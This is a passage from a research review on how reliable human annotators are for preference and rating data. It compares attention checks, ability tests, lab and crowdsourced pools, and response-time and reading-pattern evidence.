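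The researchers called an annotator reliable if the annotator's line tended to rise and fall with a reference line. In the tests, the reference was the true brightness or pitch. For the game clips, which have no true answer, it was the median line of the other annotators in the same group. The tests correctly predicted whether 16 of 20 annotators (80%) would be reliable on the clips.

This figure overstates how well the tests predicted reliability. Ten of the annotators were researchers or master's students at the University of Malta, working in one room with a researcher present, and ten were MTurk workers. All ten MTurk workers fell below the threshold on both the tests and the clips, so knowing who came from MTurk would have predicted their results equally well. The tests correctly predicted how six of the ten university annotators would do on the clips. Of the other four, three did badly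 on the tests but were reliable on the clips, and one passed the tests but fell just short on the clips.

The standard for the clips may also have been unfair to the MTurk workers. Barthet and colleagues compared each worker with the median of only four others, so a careful worker in a careless group would look unreliable. Equipment could matter too. University participants who did well on the brightness test also did well on the pitch test (a correlation of 0.89), but the MTurk workers' scores on the two tests showed no significant relation. Barthet and colleagues suggest that some workers had poor speakers or were listening to music. For work that needs sound, an ability test can therefore help identify unsuitable setups as well as unsuitable people.

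A test can also select people who are consistent but wrong. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) used a two-step selection process to find MTurk workers who could judge summaries. The chosen workers agreed strongly with one another but less than expected with experts, and the researchers concluded that the workers needed more training in judging correctness.

### Objections to attention checks

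Experienced workers may learn to recognise checks. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) found that 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the MTurk tasks posted through one recruitment service. They addressed this by recruiting people who had completed fewer than 50 tasks, and they say this gave researchers new participants without reducing quality. Their study predates the decline that Shimoni and Axelrod measured. Experience isn't necessarily harmful, since the Master workers were highly experienced and also the most consistent. The problem is that researchers learn less about a worker who passes a familiar check, and training people to pass could make this worse.

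*More than just noise* cites a finding that about 61% of people who failed an instructed-response item said they had noticed it. Some of them may have misunderstood the instruction or refused to follow it.

Explicit checks can be informative, although the sums in the MTurk study support the objection that they are too easy. According to Kung et al. (2018), items that name the option to pick have been very successful at screening out careless survey respondents. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) trained statistical models to recognise inattentive people from the pattern of their answers. The models' results matched strict instruction items better than they matched comprehension questions or people's own reports of their attention, but the match was modest. With the clearest definition of inattention in one dataset, the models scored 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

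A check's failure rate measures how many people it removes, not whether those who remain give better answers. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of respondents failed the first check and 24% failed the second. The researchers take these rates as a sign that both checks clearly improved the data, which the rates alone don't show. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check that was meant to be simple and visible. The researchers had selected participants in advance, run several pilots and paid a bonus for passing the check, but still spent almost £800 on poor annotations. They concluded that crowd workers aren't suited to subjective judgements of long texts.

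Checks may also change the behaviour they measure, because a trick question can make people wary or insult them. Oppenheimer and colleagues received no complaints from hundreds of participants. In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) placed a check either before or after survey questions whose answers are known to depend on context. The order made no difference, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a fairly small effect. However, earlier experiments with reasoning tasks had found that a prior check changed how people approached the problems. Comparing two long answers may be more like a reasoning task than a survey, so the finding of no effect may not apply to it.

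Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend making the check resemble the rest of the task, because someone who skips an unusual paragraph may still read the ordinary questions. Failing the check would then predict little. For preference data, this favours gold items that look like normal comparisons, rather than arithmetic questions or hidden instructions.

The strongest objection is that a single check is a weak measure. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) discusses a survey with four similar checks on different topics. Results on one check correlated at only 0.41 to 0.47 with results on the other three. If 70% of people pass each of two checks and the correlation is 0.41, 82% of those who pass the first will pass the second, but so will 41% of those who fail the first.

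An attention check can fail people who answer carefully elsewhere and pass people whose judgements are unreliable. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), eight people chose a wrong option on an attention item but wrote sensible, relevant answers elsewhere. The researchers kept their data and recorded the failure as a variable for the analysis. Another 33 people left the item blank, apparently because the survey software didn't require an answer. An automatic exclusion rule would therefore have removed 41 people, only eight of whom had chosen a wrong option. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions (an average kappa of 0.13). The researchers excluded that annotator.

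Spreading several checks through the task reduces these errors. In the survey with four checks, an experimental effect was weaker among people who passed none or one than among those who passed all four, as one would expect if more attentive people pass more checks. But selecting only people who pass every check still excludes some careful people who slip and includes some careless people who get lucky.

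### Attentive people with unstable preferences

Even a perfect attention check would not guarantee that annotators agree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. They gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 cases, and when they rated a pair again with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. These results indicate that the annotators were paying attention, but they still disagreed, particularly about meaning. The correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.688 for similarity of form and 0.445 for similarity of meaning.

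One person's preferences can also be unstable, as the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Slight preferences were consistent only 58.6% of the time, but that is still above chance. With five response options, including "about the same", someone clicking at random the second time would favour the answer they had originally preferred only 40% of the time. Some of the changes may also have been small moves from a slight preference to a tie.

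The researchers screened out 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. They responded to the repeat test by developing and testing their reward model on only the 291 of the remaining 821 comparisons that showed a strong preference, rather than by tightening the checks. This makes sense if many of the inconsistent choices were close calls, but it also means that the model's accuracy was measured on easier cases than users would often face.

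Experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared AI-written research reports, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (a kappa of 0.503) than on the arts (0.348).

The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how accurately a model trained on these labels can predict them, but the limit can be higher. Suppose an annotator has an 80% chance of preferring answer A each time they compare it with answer B. Two of their judgements will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. Annotators who agree with themselves only 68% of the time can therefore still provide useful labels, if their inconsistency is random.

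The right check depends on the fault developers want to find. Instruction and attention checks can predict whether answers will be better than noise, if people can't pass by spotting an odd-looking item or agreeing with everything. Ability tests are more promising for predicting performance on similar work, but the evidence is limited. Agreement with other annotators doesn't guarantee correct answers. To find out whether a preference is stable, researchers have to show the same comparison again.

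## Are supervised participants more attentive and reliable than crowd workers?

An experimenter in the room can see whether a participant is reading the answers or looking at a phone, and knows that a person, not an AI agent, is choosing. Because no attention check reveals as much, many researchers expect better data from a lab. But supervised participants also tend to be younger than crowd workers, many are students, and they often take part for course credit or a voucher instead of cash. Any of these differences could explain a gap in data quality between a lab and a crowdsourcing platform.

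Students and crowd workers also overlap. *Beyond Labels* (2026) timed 101 Prolific annotators as they selected and ranked words, and 69 of them were students. So it matters whether the "students" in a comparison were watched by an experimenter or were just enrolled at a university.

### One preference test in three pools

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, ran the same preference test in a lab, on Prolific and on MTurk, with 24 people in each pool. Participants watched two short videos of an animated figure talking and gesturing, with the same speech in both, and chose the one with the more human-like movements or answered that they were equal. One set of gestures came from a model that used both the words and the sound of the speech. The other came from a model that used only the sound and mostly produced simple movements in time with the voice.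 Neither choice was wrong, as is also the case when people compare two decent chatbot answers.

The lab participants lived in Stockholm and signed up through Facebook, and 66% were students. Each used the same laptop in the same room, with a researcher present throughout. On Prolific, the researchers recruited people of similar age, gender, education and employment, although only 46% were students. MTurk didn't allow such close matching. Its workers had an average age of 41, compared with 28 in the other two pools, and none were students.

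Everyone practised on five pairs and then judged 21, six of which were attention checks. In four of these, a written message or a synthetic voice told participants to report the video as broken. In the other two checks, the two videos were identical.

| Measure | Lab compared with Prolific and MTurk |
|---|---|
| Preferred gestures | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
| Agreement with other participants and with oneself | No significant difference |
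| Instructions to report a video as broken | 21 of 24 people passed all four in the lab; everyone did online |
| Identical videos | No significant difference (p = 0.91) |
| Time per pair | No significant difference (p = 0.54), but more variation on MTurk |
| Length of an optional comment at the end | Longer in the lab (p < 0.001) |

All three people who missed an instruction to report a video were in the lab, and each missed a written message. This is weak evidence that lab participants are less attentive, because all three failures would be in the same pool about 10% of the time even if the pool made no difference. But it shows that having a researcher in the room doesn't guarantee that participants read what is on the screen.

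Far more people failed the checks that used identical videos. Of the 72 participants, 32 got at least one of the two checks wrong, and at least 29 of those 32 had passed every other check. They may have been skimming, but the videos in each pair played separately, so an attentive viewer could also have imagined a difference when comparing the second with a memory of the first.

Jonell and colleagues suggest that the lab participants' longer comments show more effort and commitment. Politeness could also explain them, since it is harder to leave a comment box empty when the researcher is in the room. The longer comments didn't come with any detectable improvement in the judgements.

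With 24 people per pool, the study could detect only large differences in how often people failed a check. If 10% of lab participants failed, about 45% of MTurk workers would have to fail for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No MTurk worker missed an instruction to report a video, but even if 12% of such workers usually fail, a sample of 24 would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

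The comparison of preferences is better supported, because each pool supplied about 360 judgements. Jonell and colleagues put its statistical power at 0.95, but power depends on the size of the difference being tested for, and 15 judgements from one person carry less information than 15 from different people. The results make it unlikely that most of these online workers were clicking at random, but they don't show that the three pools were equally good.

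The incentives also differed, which may have favoured the lab. The researchers told lab participants that they would lose their cinema voucher if they failed too many attention checks, although everyone would have received it anyway. Online participants knew only that part of their pay depended on finishing "successfully", a term kept vague to avoid revealing the checks.

### Why an earlier study lost most of its workers

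The MTurk workers' good performance was a surprise because an earlier study of the same gesture models had lost most of its MTurk participants. In the first experiment for *Gesticulator* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2020), 600 people on MTurk started, and the researchers kept the data of 123. The other 477 failed the attention checks, had technical problems or stopped early. In the later three-pool study, no MTurk worker ran out of time or missed an instruction to report a video.

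Jonell and colleagues point to differences between the studies in pay and in the type of check. They paid about $9.40 for a 20-minute task, or $28.20 an hour, while the earlier study paid about $9 an hour. In the earlier study, the researchers badly distorted the sound or picture of four videos and asked people to report any problems. The software removed anyone who missed two of the four. Workers had to realise that the distortion was something to report, whereas in the later study the video included an instruction to report it.

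An implicit check of this kind can remove people who are paying attention. A participant who is asked which figure moves more naturally can answer without hearing the sound properly, and might reasonably carry on. But the explicit instructions may have been so easy that even people who were only half watching could follow them.

Because pay and checks changed together, we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. In two follow-up experiments in *Gesticulator*, the researchers raised the fee from $3 to $5, explained more clearly how to report a faulty video, and asked fewer kinds of question, but kept the distorted videos. They still lost 43 of 70 people in one experiment and 31 of 51 in the other, about 61% in both. That is better than 80%, but it suggests that a modest raise and clearer instructions don't solve the problem while the implicit checks remain. The new fee was still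 well below what Jonell and colleagues paid, so pay could still have a strong effect.

The MTurk workers in the three-pool study were also unusually experienced. Jonell and colleagues admitted only people in the United States who had completed at least 10,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, so the results may not apply to typical MTurk workers.

### Students and crowd workers who passed the same quizzes

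A second direct comparison of preferences had a different result. In *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016), 42 university students took a series of online polls while a researcher supervised them, and 164 MTurk workers took the polls unsupervised. Each poll covered five items, such as films, famous places or mathematicians. Participants chose the item they preferred from each of the ten possible pairs.

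Both groups had to pass two checks. First, they took a poll in which they had to choose the larger number in every pair. Then, before each poll, they took a familiarity quiz in which they saw each item and picked its name from a list. Wang and Zaman kept only the data of people with perfect scores.

| | Supervised students | MTurk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the less popular item of a pair | 21% | 30% |
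| Average response time | 3.18 seconds | 2.11 seconds |
| Correlation between how evenly a pair split the group and how long people took | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Someone who clicks at random chooses the less popular item half the time, so random clicking pushes the share of such choices towards 50%. If attentive workers had the same tastes as the students, about three in ten of the workers' choices would have to be random to raise that share from 21% to 30%.

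The workers also answered about a third faster. The students took around two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and l'Hôpital, where 89% of them preferred Gauss, but 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, which split them 59 to 41. Workers slowed down less for close pairs, as one would expect if some of them weren't weighing the options. (Wang and Zaman also report correlations of 0.84 and 0.55 for the same comparison, but the students' figure is higher in both versions.)

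Wang and Zaman conclude that the workers were less engaged, perhaps because nobody was supervising them. If they are right, perfect scores on an attention check and a familiarity quiz don't guarantee that workers are as engaged as supervised participants. This is to be expected, because choosing the larger of two numbers shows only that someone was paying attention at the start, and recognising Gauss shows only that they can name him. Neither shows that they will think about the preference choices they make later.

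However, differences in taste could produce much the same results. Students at one university probably have more in common than a large group of crowd workers, and many of them may have learned about Gauss in class. When half a group strongly prefers one film and half strongly prefers another, the group's choices split evenly, although each person decides quickly. A group with more varied tastes would therefore look more random, answer faster on evenly split pairs, and show a weaker link between the split and response time, even if no one was careless.

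Wang and Zaman's averages can't separate these explanations, because they combine choices from many people. Showing each person some pairs twice would help, since people with unusual tastes should still answer consistently. The workers' averages also include 20 pairs that the students never judged, from polls on Democratic presidents and rappers.

The difference also did not hold for every individual. Wang and Zaman used a model of choices and response times to estimate each person's engagement, and their estimates for some workers were about as high as for some students.

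### Matching averages from unreliable individuals

Researchers who test sound and video quality have long compared crowd workers with lab participants, usually by comparing average ratings. These averages can agree closely. In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020), workers rated speech recordings with twelve combinations of background noise and distortion. Their average ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.974 with lab ratings.

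Each of those averages came from about 86 valid ratings, so many individual errors could cancel out. A correlation can also stay high when many people are careless. Suppose 30% of raters choose at random on a five-point scale. A recording that careful listeners rate 4.5 will average 4.05, and one that they rate 1.5 will average 1.95. Every average moves 30% of the way towards 3, the middle of the scale, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

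In *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024), university students in a small pilot gave lower ratings to bad videos and higher ratings to good videos than crowd workers did. The researchers suggest that the students were already familiar with common video faults, while most of the workers weren't. Careless ratings among the workers could also have contributed to the difference, although the workers' ratings were consistent as a group.

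Checks can bring average online ratings closer to lab averages. In *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022), ratings that passed all the researchers' criteria correlated significantly better with lab scores than the other ratings did. Some of the gap between online and lab ratings came from equipment. In pretests, asking workers to calibrate their screens raised the share of correct answers on a brightness check by 19%. A lab can avoid differences between screens by giving everyone the same one.

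Preference datasets rarely have 86 judgements of the same item, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one. A close match between average ratings is therefore only limited evidence that single labels are reliable.

### Students whom nobody watches

Many psychology departments run subject pools, in which students take part in experiments for course credit. Researchers sometimes treat these students as a higher-quality alternative to crowd workers, but many of the students now take part unsupervised, on their own computers.

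Jonell and colleagues cite three experiments, published in 2016, in which students did much worse than MTurk workers at following hidden instructions. In the first, 95% of workers and 39% of students passed an instructional manipulation check. The workers might have seen that check before, so the researchers wrote a new one, which 96% of workers and 26% of students passed. In the third, they put the hidden instruction in a short introduction instead of a long paragraph, and 25.5% of workers and 2.2% of students passed.

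The workers were attentive to more than trick questions. The third experiment also included the soda problem that Oppenheimer and colleagues used. Workers offered clearly more for soda from a resort than from a grocery store, while among students the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

Incentives probably explain much of this, because the students had much less to lose by answering carelessly than the workers did. The workers had approval rates of at least 95%, and on MTurk a careless answer can lose someone the payment and lower that rate.

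Supervised students don't always read the instructions. In a replication project from 2014, MTurk workers passed an instructional manipulation check 94% of the time, significantly more often than students in supervised labs at 15 of 19 North American colleges. At the other four, 87% to 90% of students passed, which was comparable to the workers. Supervised students did better than workers in an earlier comparison, but language may account for the difference. The survey was in English and admitted workers from any country, and native speakers passed the check 71% of the time, compared with 29% for non-native speakers.

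These results come from a time when MTurk workers were more careful. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to about 2,600 people from five sources, including students who took it online for course credit. Each person watched one of three short videos about sustainability and later had to identify it. They also answered a question about government investment in green energy twice, with 21 questions in between.

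| Source | Identified the video | Correlation between first and second answers | Met the standard for high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 52% | 0.54 | 26% |
| MTurk with CloudResearch's filters | 82% | 0.87 | 62% |
| Prolific | 83% | 0.87 | 68% |
| Qualtrics panels | 75% | 0.88 | 53% |
| Students online | 73% | 0.69 | 53% |

CloudResearch lets researchers recruit MTurk workers from a list it has vetted. To count as high quality, a respondent had to fail no more than one of five attention checks, spend at least three minutes on the survey, and meet several other conditions. MTurk did worst even though the researchers required an approval rate of at least 95% and 100 earlier surveys. Nearly all its workers (98.4%) could multiply three by four, which again shows that easy checks reveal little. At the end, 46% of them ticked a box saying their own data should count as low quality.

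The students were more reliable than ordinary MTurk workers but less consistent than people on Prolific, at least on the repeated question. Their overall score understates their attention because many students opened the survey, left and started again, so 23% of the entries failed the requirement for a unique ID. About 68% of the remaining entries met the standard, the same share as on Prolific, although Douglas and colleagues didn't test students, who share a campus, for duplicate locations. Students also left more questions blank than any other group, so some of those counted as failing the sum may have quit before they reached it.

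Douglas and colleagues paid $1.90 for each high-quality respondent on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk, where the basic pay was the same but more of the data was unusable. The students cost nothing, but recruiting them took a whole 14-week term.

### Separating the room from the people

To find out whether a lab improves attention, researchers need to test the same kind of people in more than one setting. Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta did this in *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2023) with University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, some in a physical lab and others joining remotely over Zoom. They then spent about $1,650 on each of three online pools: ordinary MTurk workers, MTurk workers on CloudResearch's approved list, and Prolific.

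Participants played four games in which two people each chose between two options, and their choices together determined what both earned. In two of the games, one option paid a player more whatever the other player chose. For example, it paid $17 instead of $16 if the other player also chose it, and $12 instead of $10 if the other player didn't. It also raised the two players' total earnings, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a reason to refuse it.

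In the lab, 10.8% of students chose the worse option at least once in two games, compared with 36.9% of ordinary MTurk workers. The true share of inattentive people must be higher, because someone choosing at random gets both games right a quarter of the time. Rigotti and colleagues corrected for this and for people who always picked the first option.

The other two games measured how much people responded to a subtler difference. Both were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if they cooperate than if neither does. The second game offered better terms for cooperating, and earlier lab research suggested that cooperation would be about 17 percentage points higher than in the first.

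| Pool | People | Cost per person | Estimated inattentive share | Rise in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the lab | 74 | $22.08 | 14.4% | 12.2 points |
| Students on Zoom | 74 | $21.75 | 21.6% | 12.2 points |
| MTurk | 548 | $3.01 | 55.4% | None; it fell slightly |
| MTurk, approved list | 541 | $3.23 | 16.0% | 7.4 points |
| Prolific | 385 | $4.36 | 17.5% | About 1 point |

Students behaved much the same on Zoom as in the lab. Those on Zoom chose a worse option somewhat more often, but the difference was about 12 people compared with 8 and could easily be due to chance. Cooperation rose by exactly as much in both groups. However, the experimenters could still see the students on Zoom, so this comparison tests the effect of location rather than supervision.

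The choice of online pool mattered much more. More than half of the 548 ordinary MTurk workers seemed to ignore the payments, although everyone in the analysis had correctly answered a comprehension question. Among the 162 who happened to be on CloudResearch's approved list, an estimated 18.9% were inattentive, which implies around 70% among the rest. An average for "MTurk workers" therefore combines two very different groups, which may help explain why studies of the platform disagree.

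Inattention alone wouldn't make the lab a better buy. Random choices shrink a real effect in proportion to the share of inattentive people, but the noise in an average falls with the square root of the sample size. Multiplying the attentive share by that square root gives a rough score, on which seven mostly careless workers rate higher than one careful student. The lab scores 7, ordinary MTurk 10, Prolific 16 and the approved list 20.

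That calculation assumes that attentive people respond equally strongly wherever they are recruited, but the prisoner's dilemma results suggest that they don't. Prolific participants were about as good as lab students at avoiding an obviously bad option, yet they barely reacted to the subtler change. When Rigotti and colleagues made the difference between the games much larger, cooperation changed by about 26 points on both Prolific and the approved list, roughly half of what they would have expected in a lab.

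Gold items are like the games with an obviously bad option. If the same pattern holds for preference data, annotators could pass every gold item and still miss small differences between two good answers. But the difference in stakes might also explain the weak response. Lab students knew they would be paid for one of their four decisions, while online participants had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of theirs. A dollar's difference between two options in a single game was therefore worth an average of 25 cents to a lab student and 2.5 cents to an online participant.

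### Monitoring students from the same university

The clearest test of monitoring used a memory task rather than a preference task. In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023) studied 255 psychology students at the University of Geneva. Forty worked in a lab, with an experimenter in the next room and a microphone recording them. The other 215 did the same task online, unmonitored. The researchers also tested 300 people on Prolific and 196 on MTurk.

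Participants memorised four letters, checked four sums, and then judged whether four test letters matched the ones they had seen. They did this 70 times, after practising until they got at least 75% right. In the last ten rounds, they had to keep saying "mamma mia" aloud. Doing so stops people from silently repeating the letters, so their memory should get worse. If it doesn't, they probably weren't saying the words.

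The researchers first removed people with abnormal response times or very low accuracy, who made up 7.5% of the lab students and 8.4% of the online students. Among those who remained, every lab student remembered less while saying "mamma mia", compared with 84% of online students, 83% of people on Prolific and 58% of MTurk workers. In a third test, the researchers checked whether people responded faster to the first letter in the sequence, as they should if they had rehearsed the letters in order. The two groups of students again did equally well.

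88% of lab students passed all three tests, compared with 73% of online students, 71% of people on Prolific and 35% of MTurk workers. The gap between the two groups of students wasn't statistically significant and was less than half the size of the gap between Prolific and MTurk. Uittenhove and colleagues conclude that the choice of participants matters more than whether they work in a lab.

Monitoring made a clear difference only to whether participants followed the "mamma mia" instruction, which is tedious, and nobody could hear whether online students were following it. Reading two long chatbot answers in full is also tedious, and software can't easily tell whether someone has done it, so supervision might help most with this part of an annotator's work. But the lab group was small, and some of its members were paid 15 Swiss francs, while all the online students worked for course credit.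 The money may have made those lab participants more willing to keep talking.

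## How do choice and timing patterns differ between online annotators and students in a lab?

Software can record every choice and how long it took without supervision, so this evidence of engagement is easy to collect. Studies disagree, however, about whether online annotators are faster or slower than people in a lab. Wang and Zaman's MTurk workers chose about a third faster than their supervised students, while Jonell and colleagues found no significant difference in time per pair. *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* reports replications of language experiments in which MTurk participants were considerably slower than lab participants, perhaps because they were older and worked in uncontrolled surroundings.

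A quick answer is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have a clear preference, may be content with a rough impression, or may not have read the options at all. A model from psychology helps separate how strongly annotators prefer an option from how carefully they chose it.

### How care and preference affect speed

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts, on average, towards the preferred option at a rate v, which is higher when the preference is stronger. Random noise pushes the balance back and forth. The annotator picks one option when the balance reaches +a and the other when it reaches −a. A more cautious annotator has a higher barrier a and so needs more evidence before choosing.

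Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow when the noise has a standard size of one unit:

P(preferred option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. If v is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and the choice takes a² units of time on average. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av.

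| Preference strength (v) | Caution (a) | Chance of picking the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

The first two rows describe people with the same slight preference. The hasty person picks the preferred option 73% of the time, and the cautious person picks it 88% of the time but takes more than three times as long. Two pools of annotators can likewise have the same preferences but differ in speed and consistency. A reward model fitted to the cautious pool's choices would have a gap of 2 between the two options' scores, compared with 1 for the hasty pool, as if the cautious pool had a stronger preference.

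Comparing times between people is risky for the same reason. The hasty person takes 0.92 units to choose when their preference is slight, while the cautious person takes 1.00 units even when their preference is four times as strong.

Low caution also makes people slow down less for close choices. Going from the strong preference to the slight one adds 0.44 units to the hasty person's time and 2.05 to the cautious person's. Lower caution could therefore explain why Wang and Zaman's MTurk workers were faster and less consistent, as could random clicking and varied tastes. If we treat the average pair as typical and assume everyone had the same tastes, lowering the barrier by about a third would raise the share of unpopular choices from the students' 21% to the workers' 30%.

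With enough choices from one person, researchers can in principle estimate caution (a) and preference strength (v) separately. If they score each choice +1 for the preferred option and −1 for the other, the average score divided by the average time is v/a, which is 0.25 for the cautious person with the slight preference. That person's choice probabilities alone give av, which is 1. Multiplying the two gives v² = 0.25, so v is 0.5. The same calculation for the hasty person also gives 0.5.

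To apply the model, researchers must first subtract the time spent on anything other than deciding, such as taking in the options and moving the mouse. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this time as constant for pictures, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. When people compare two long chatbot answers, reading probably takes most of the time, and they form their preference as they read. The model therefore suits quick choices between pictures better than comparisons of long texts.

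### Guessing among students, paid locals and MTurk workers

Ballard, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Using mixture modeling to examine differences in perceptual decision-making*, applied a similar model to three groups: first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland who took part for course credit, people from the local community who received 10 Australian dollars, and MTurk workers in the United States who received 4 US dollars. The students and locals worked in the lab. Half the recruiting took place in the first three weeks of a semester and half in the last three.

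In one experiment, participants judged whether a cloud of 40 dots was moving mostly left or right, with only 10% to 25% of the dots moving together. In the other, they judged whether a square contained more black or white pixels. Each participant made 800 judgements, in blocks that alternately stressed speed and accuracy. These tasks have right answers, so the researchers could measure errors directly.

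| | Students | Paid locals | MTurk workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the experiment | 146 of 146 | 125 of 128 | 238 of 283 |
| Finishers who passed every attention check | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Accuracy on moving dots, compared with paid locals | About 1.5 points lower | – | About 15 points lower |
| Accuracy on black and white squares, compared with paid locals | About 3.5 points lower | – | About 2 points lower |

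A low score can mean that someone is slightly worse on every trial, or that they are just as good but sometimes stop looking. Ballard and colleagues used a mixture model to distinguish the two. In this model, each judgement is either a decision based on the picture or a guess made without useful information from it. The fitted model estimates how often each person guessed and how efficiently they used the picture the rest of the time. Allowing for guesses improved the fit for 10 of the 12 groups.

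The MTurk workers guessed far more often than either lab group when judging moving dots, with a Bayes factor above 100 (the evidence favoured a difference by more than 100 to 1). There was no such evidence for the static squares. There was also no evidence in either task that the groups differed in how efficiently they used the picture when they weren't guessing. The only clear difference in caution was that paid locals were more cautious than students when judging the squares.

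Ballard and colleagues doubt that a general lack of motivation explains the guessing, because workers recruited in the same way did well on the squares. They suspect that some workers' devices didn't display the moving dots smoothly. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, had already warned that much of the testing environment on MTurk is outside the experimenter's control. Display problems could also degrade preference data for video or animation.

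The workers scored only slightly better than chance on the dots, but neither attention checks nor response times would have revealed this. They passed the checks more often than the people in the lab and took about as long over the dots as the other groups.

The students didn't get noticeably worse over the semester, contrary to what 51 cognitive psychologists surveyed by the researchers had expected. Students who signed up late were slightly more accurate on the moving dots than those who signed up early.

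The results have some limits as a comparison of pools. The analysis included only people who finished, and 16% of the MTurk workers had dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually patient. The groups also differed in age, pay and location all at once. Finally, the mixture model assumes that guesses tend to be slower than real decisions, which is more plausible for someone struggling to see the dots than for someone clicking as fast as possible.

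### What annotators read before choosing

Response times show how long someone spent on a comparison, but not what they looked at. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset that records annotators' reading as well as their choices. Text was blurred until the annotator moved the mouse over it. A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

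The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific with approval rates of at least 95%, and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons of chatbot answers. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words in total.

de Langis and colleagues excluded trials in which the annotator read less than 10% of the words, which removed 1.9% of trials, or about 57 of 3,000. Some of these were probably accidents, because annotators who clicked ahead by mistake couldn't go back. The rule is lenient: in a trial of average length, reading 36 words is enough. The researchers had reasons for this, since readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the", and a rambling answer may not need a full reading to be rejected. But the 1.9% is only the share of trials in which people read almost nothing. It doesn't include ordinary skimming.

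On average, annotators read 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the answers. They rarely skipped the beginning of an answer and skipped more as it went on. They also skipped about 39% more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise a worse answer early and stop reading. People could also reject an answer because they stopped before its best part. Either way, a serious mistake in the last paragraph may have little effect on the label. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers.

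Annotators read about the same share of the words whether they agreed with each other (58%) or disagreed (57%), and the difference could easily be chance. They read more slowly when they disagreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which close calls take longer and produce less consistent choices. Treating slow reading as a sign of a reliable label would therefore have been wrong on average here, although the speeds differed by only about 7%.

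Annotators re-read part of the material in 54% of trials, most often the answer they went on to choose. Such re-reading was more common among people who agreed, whereas going back and forth between the two answers was more common among people who disagreed. A last look at the chosen answer may be a final check, while repeated switching suggests indecision. Both take extra time, so total response time can't distinguish them.

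PreferRead had no supervised group, so it can't show whether students in a lab read more. The blurred text may also have changed how people read. In a pilot, 20 of 68 people mentioned the mouse tracking in their comments. Seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down, while some of the eight who liked it felt that it helped them focus. Annotators with an ordinary screen may skim more than those in PreferRead did.

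### Choice patterns that suggest low effort

If the software randomizes which answer appears on which side, a habit of clicking one side can show up in an annotator's left and right totals. Over 100 comparisons, only about 0.4% of careful annotators would choose the same side at least 65 times. Over ten comparisons, as in PreferRead, 11% would choose the same side at least eight times, so the habit is hard to detect in a short session.

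De Langis and colleagues found no overall preference for either side (p = 0.59). Pooling all annotators is useful, but it can hide opposite habits. The result would have been the same if some annotators had always clicked left and an equal number had always clicked right.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgements, annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They all leaned towards A, which may be because the A options were better more often. But if the annotators judged the same pairs, differences in quality between the options can't explain why the person at 70% stands out from the rest.

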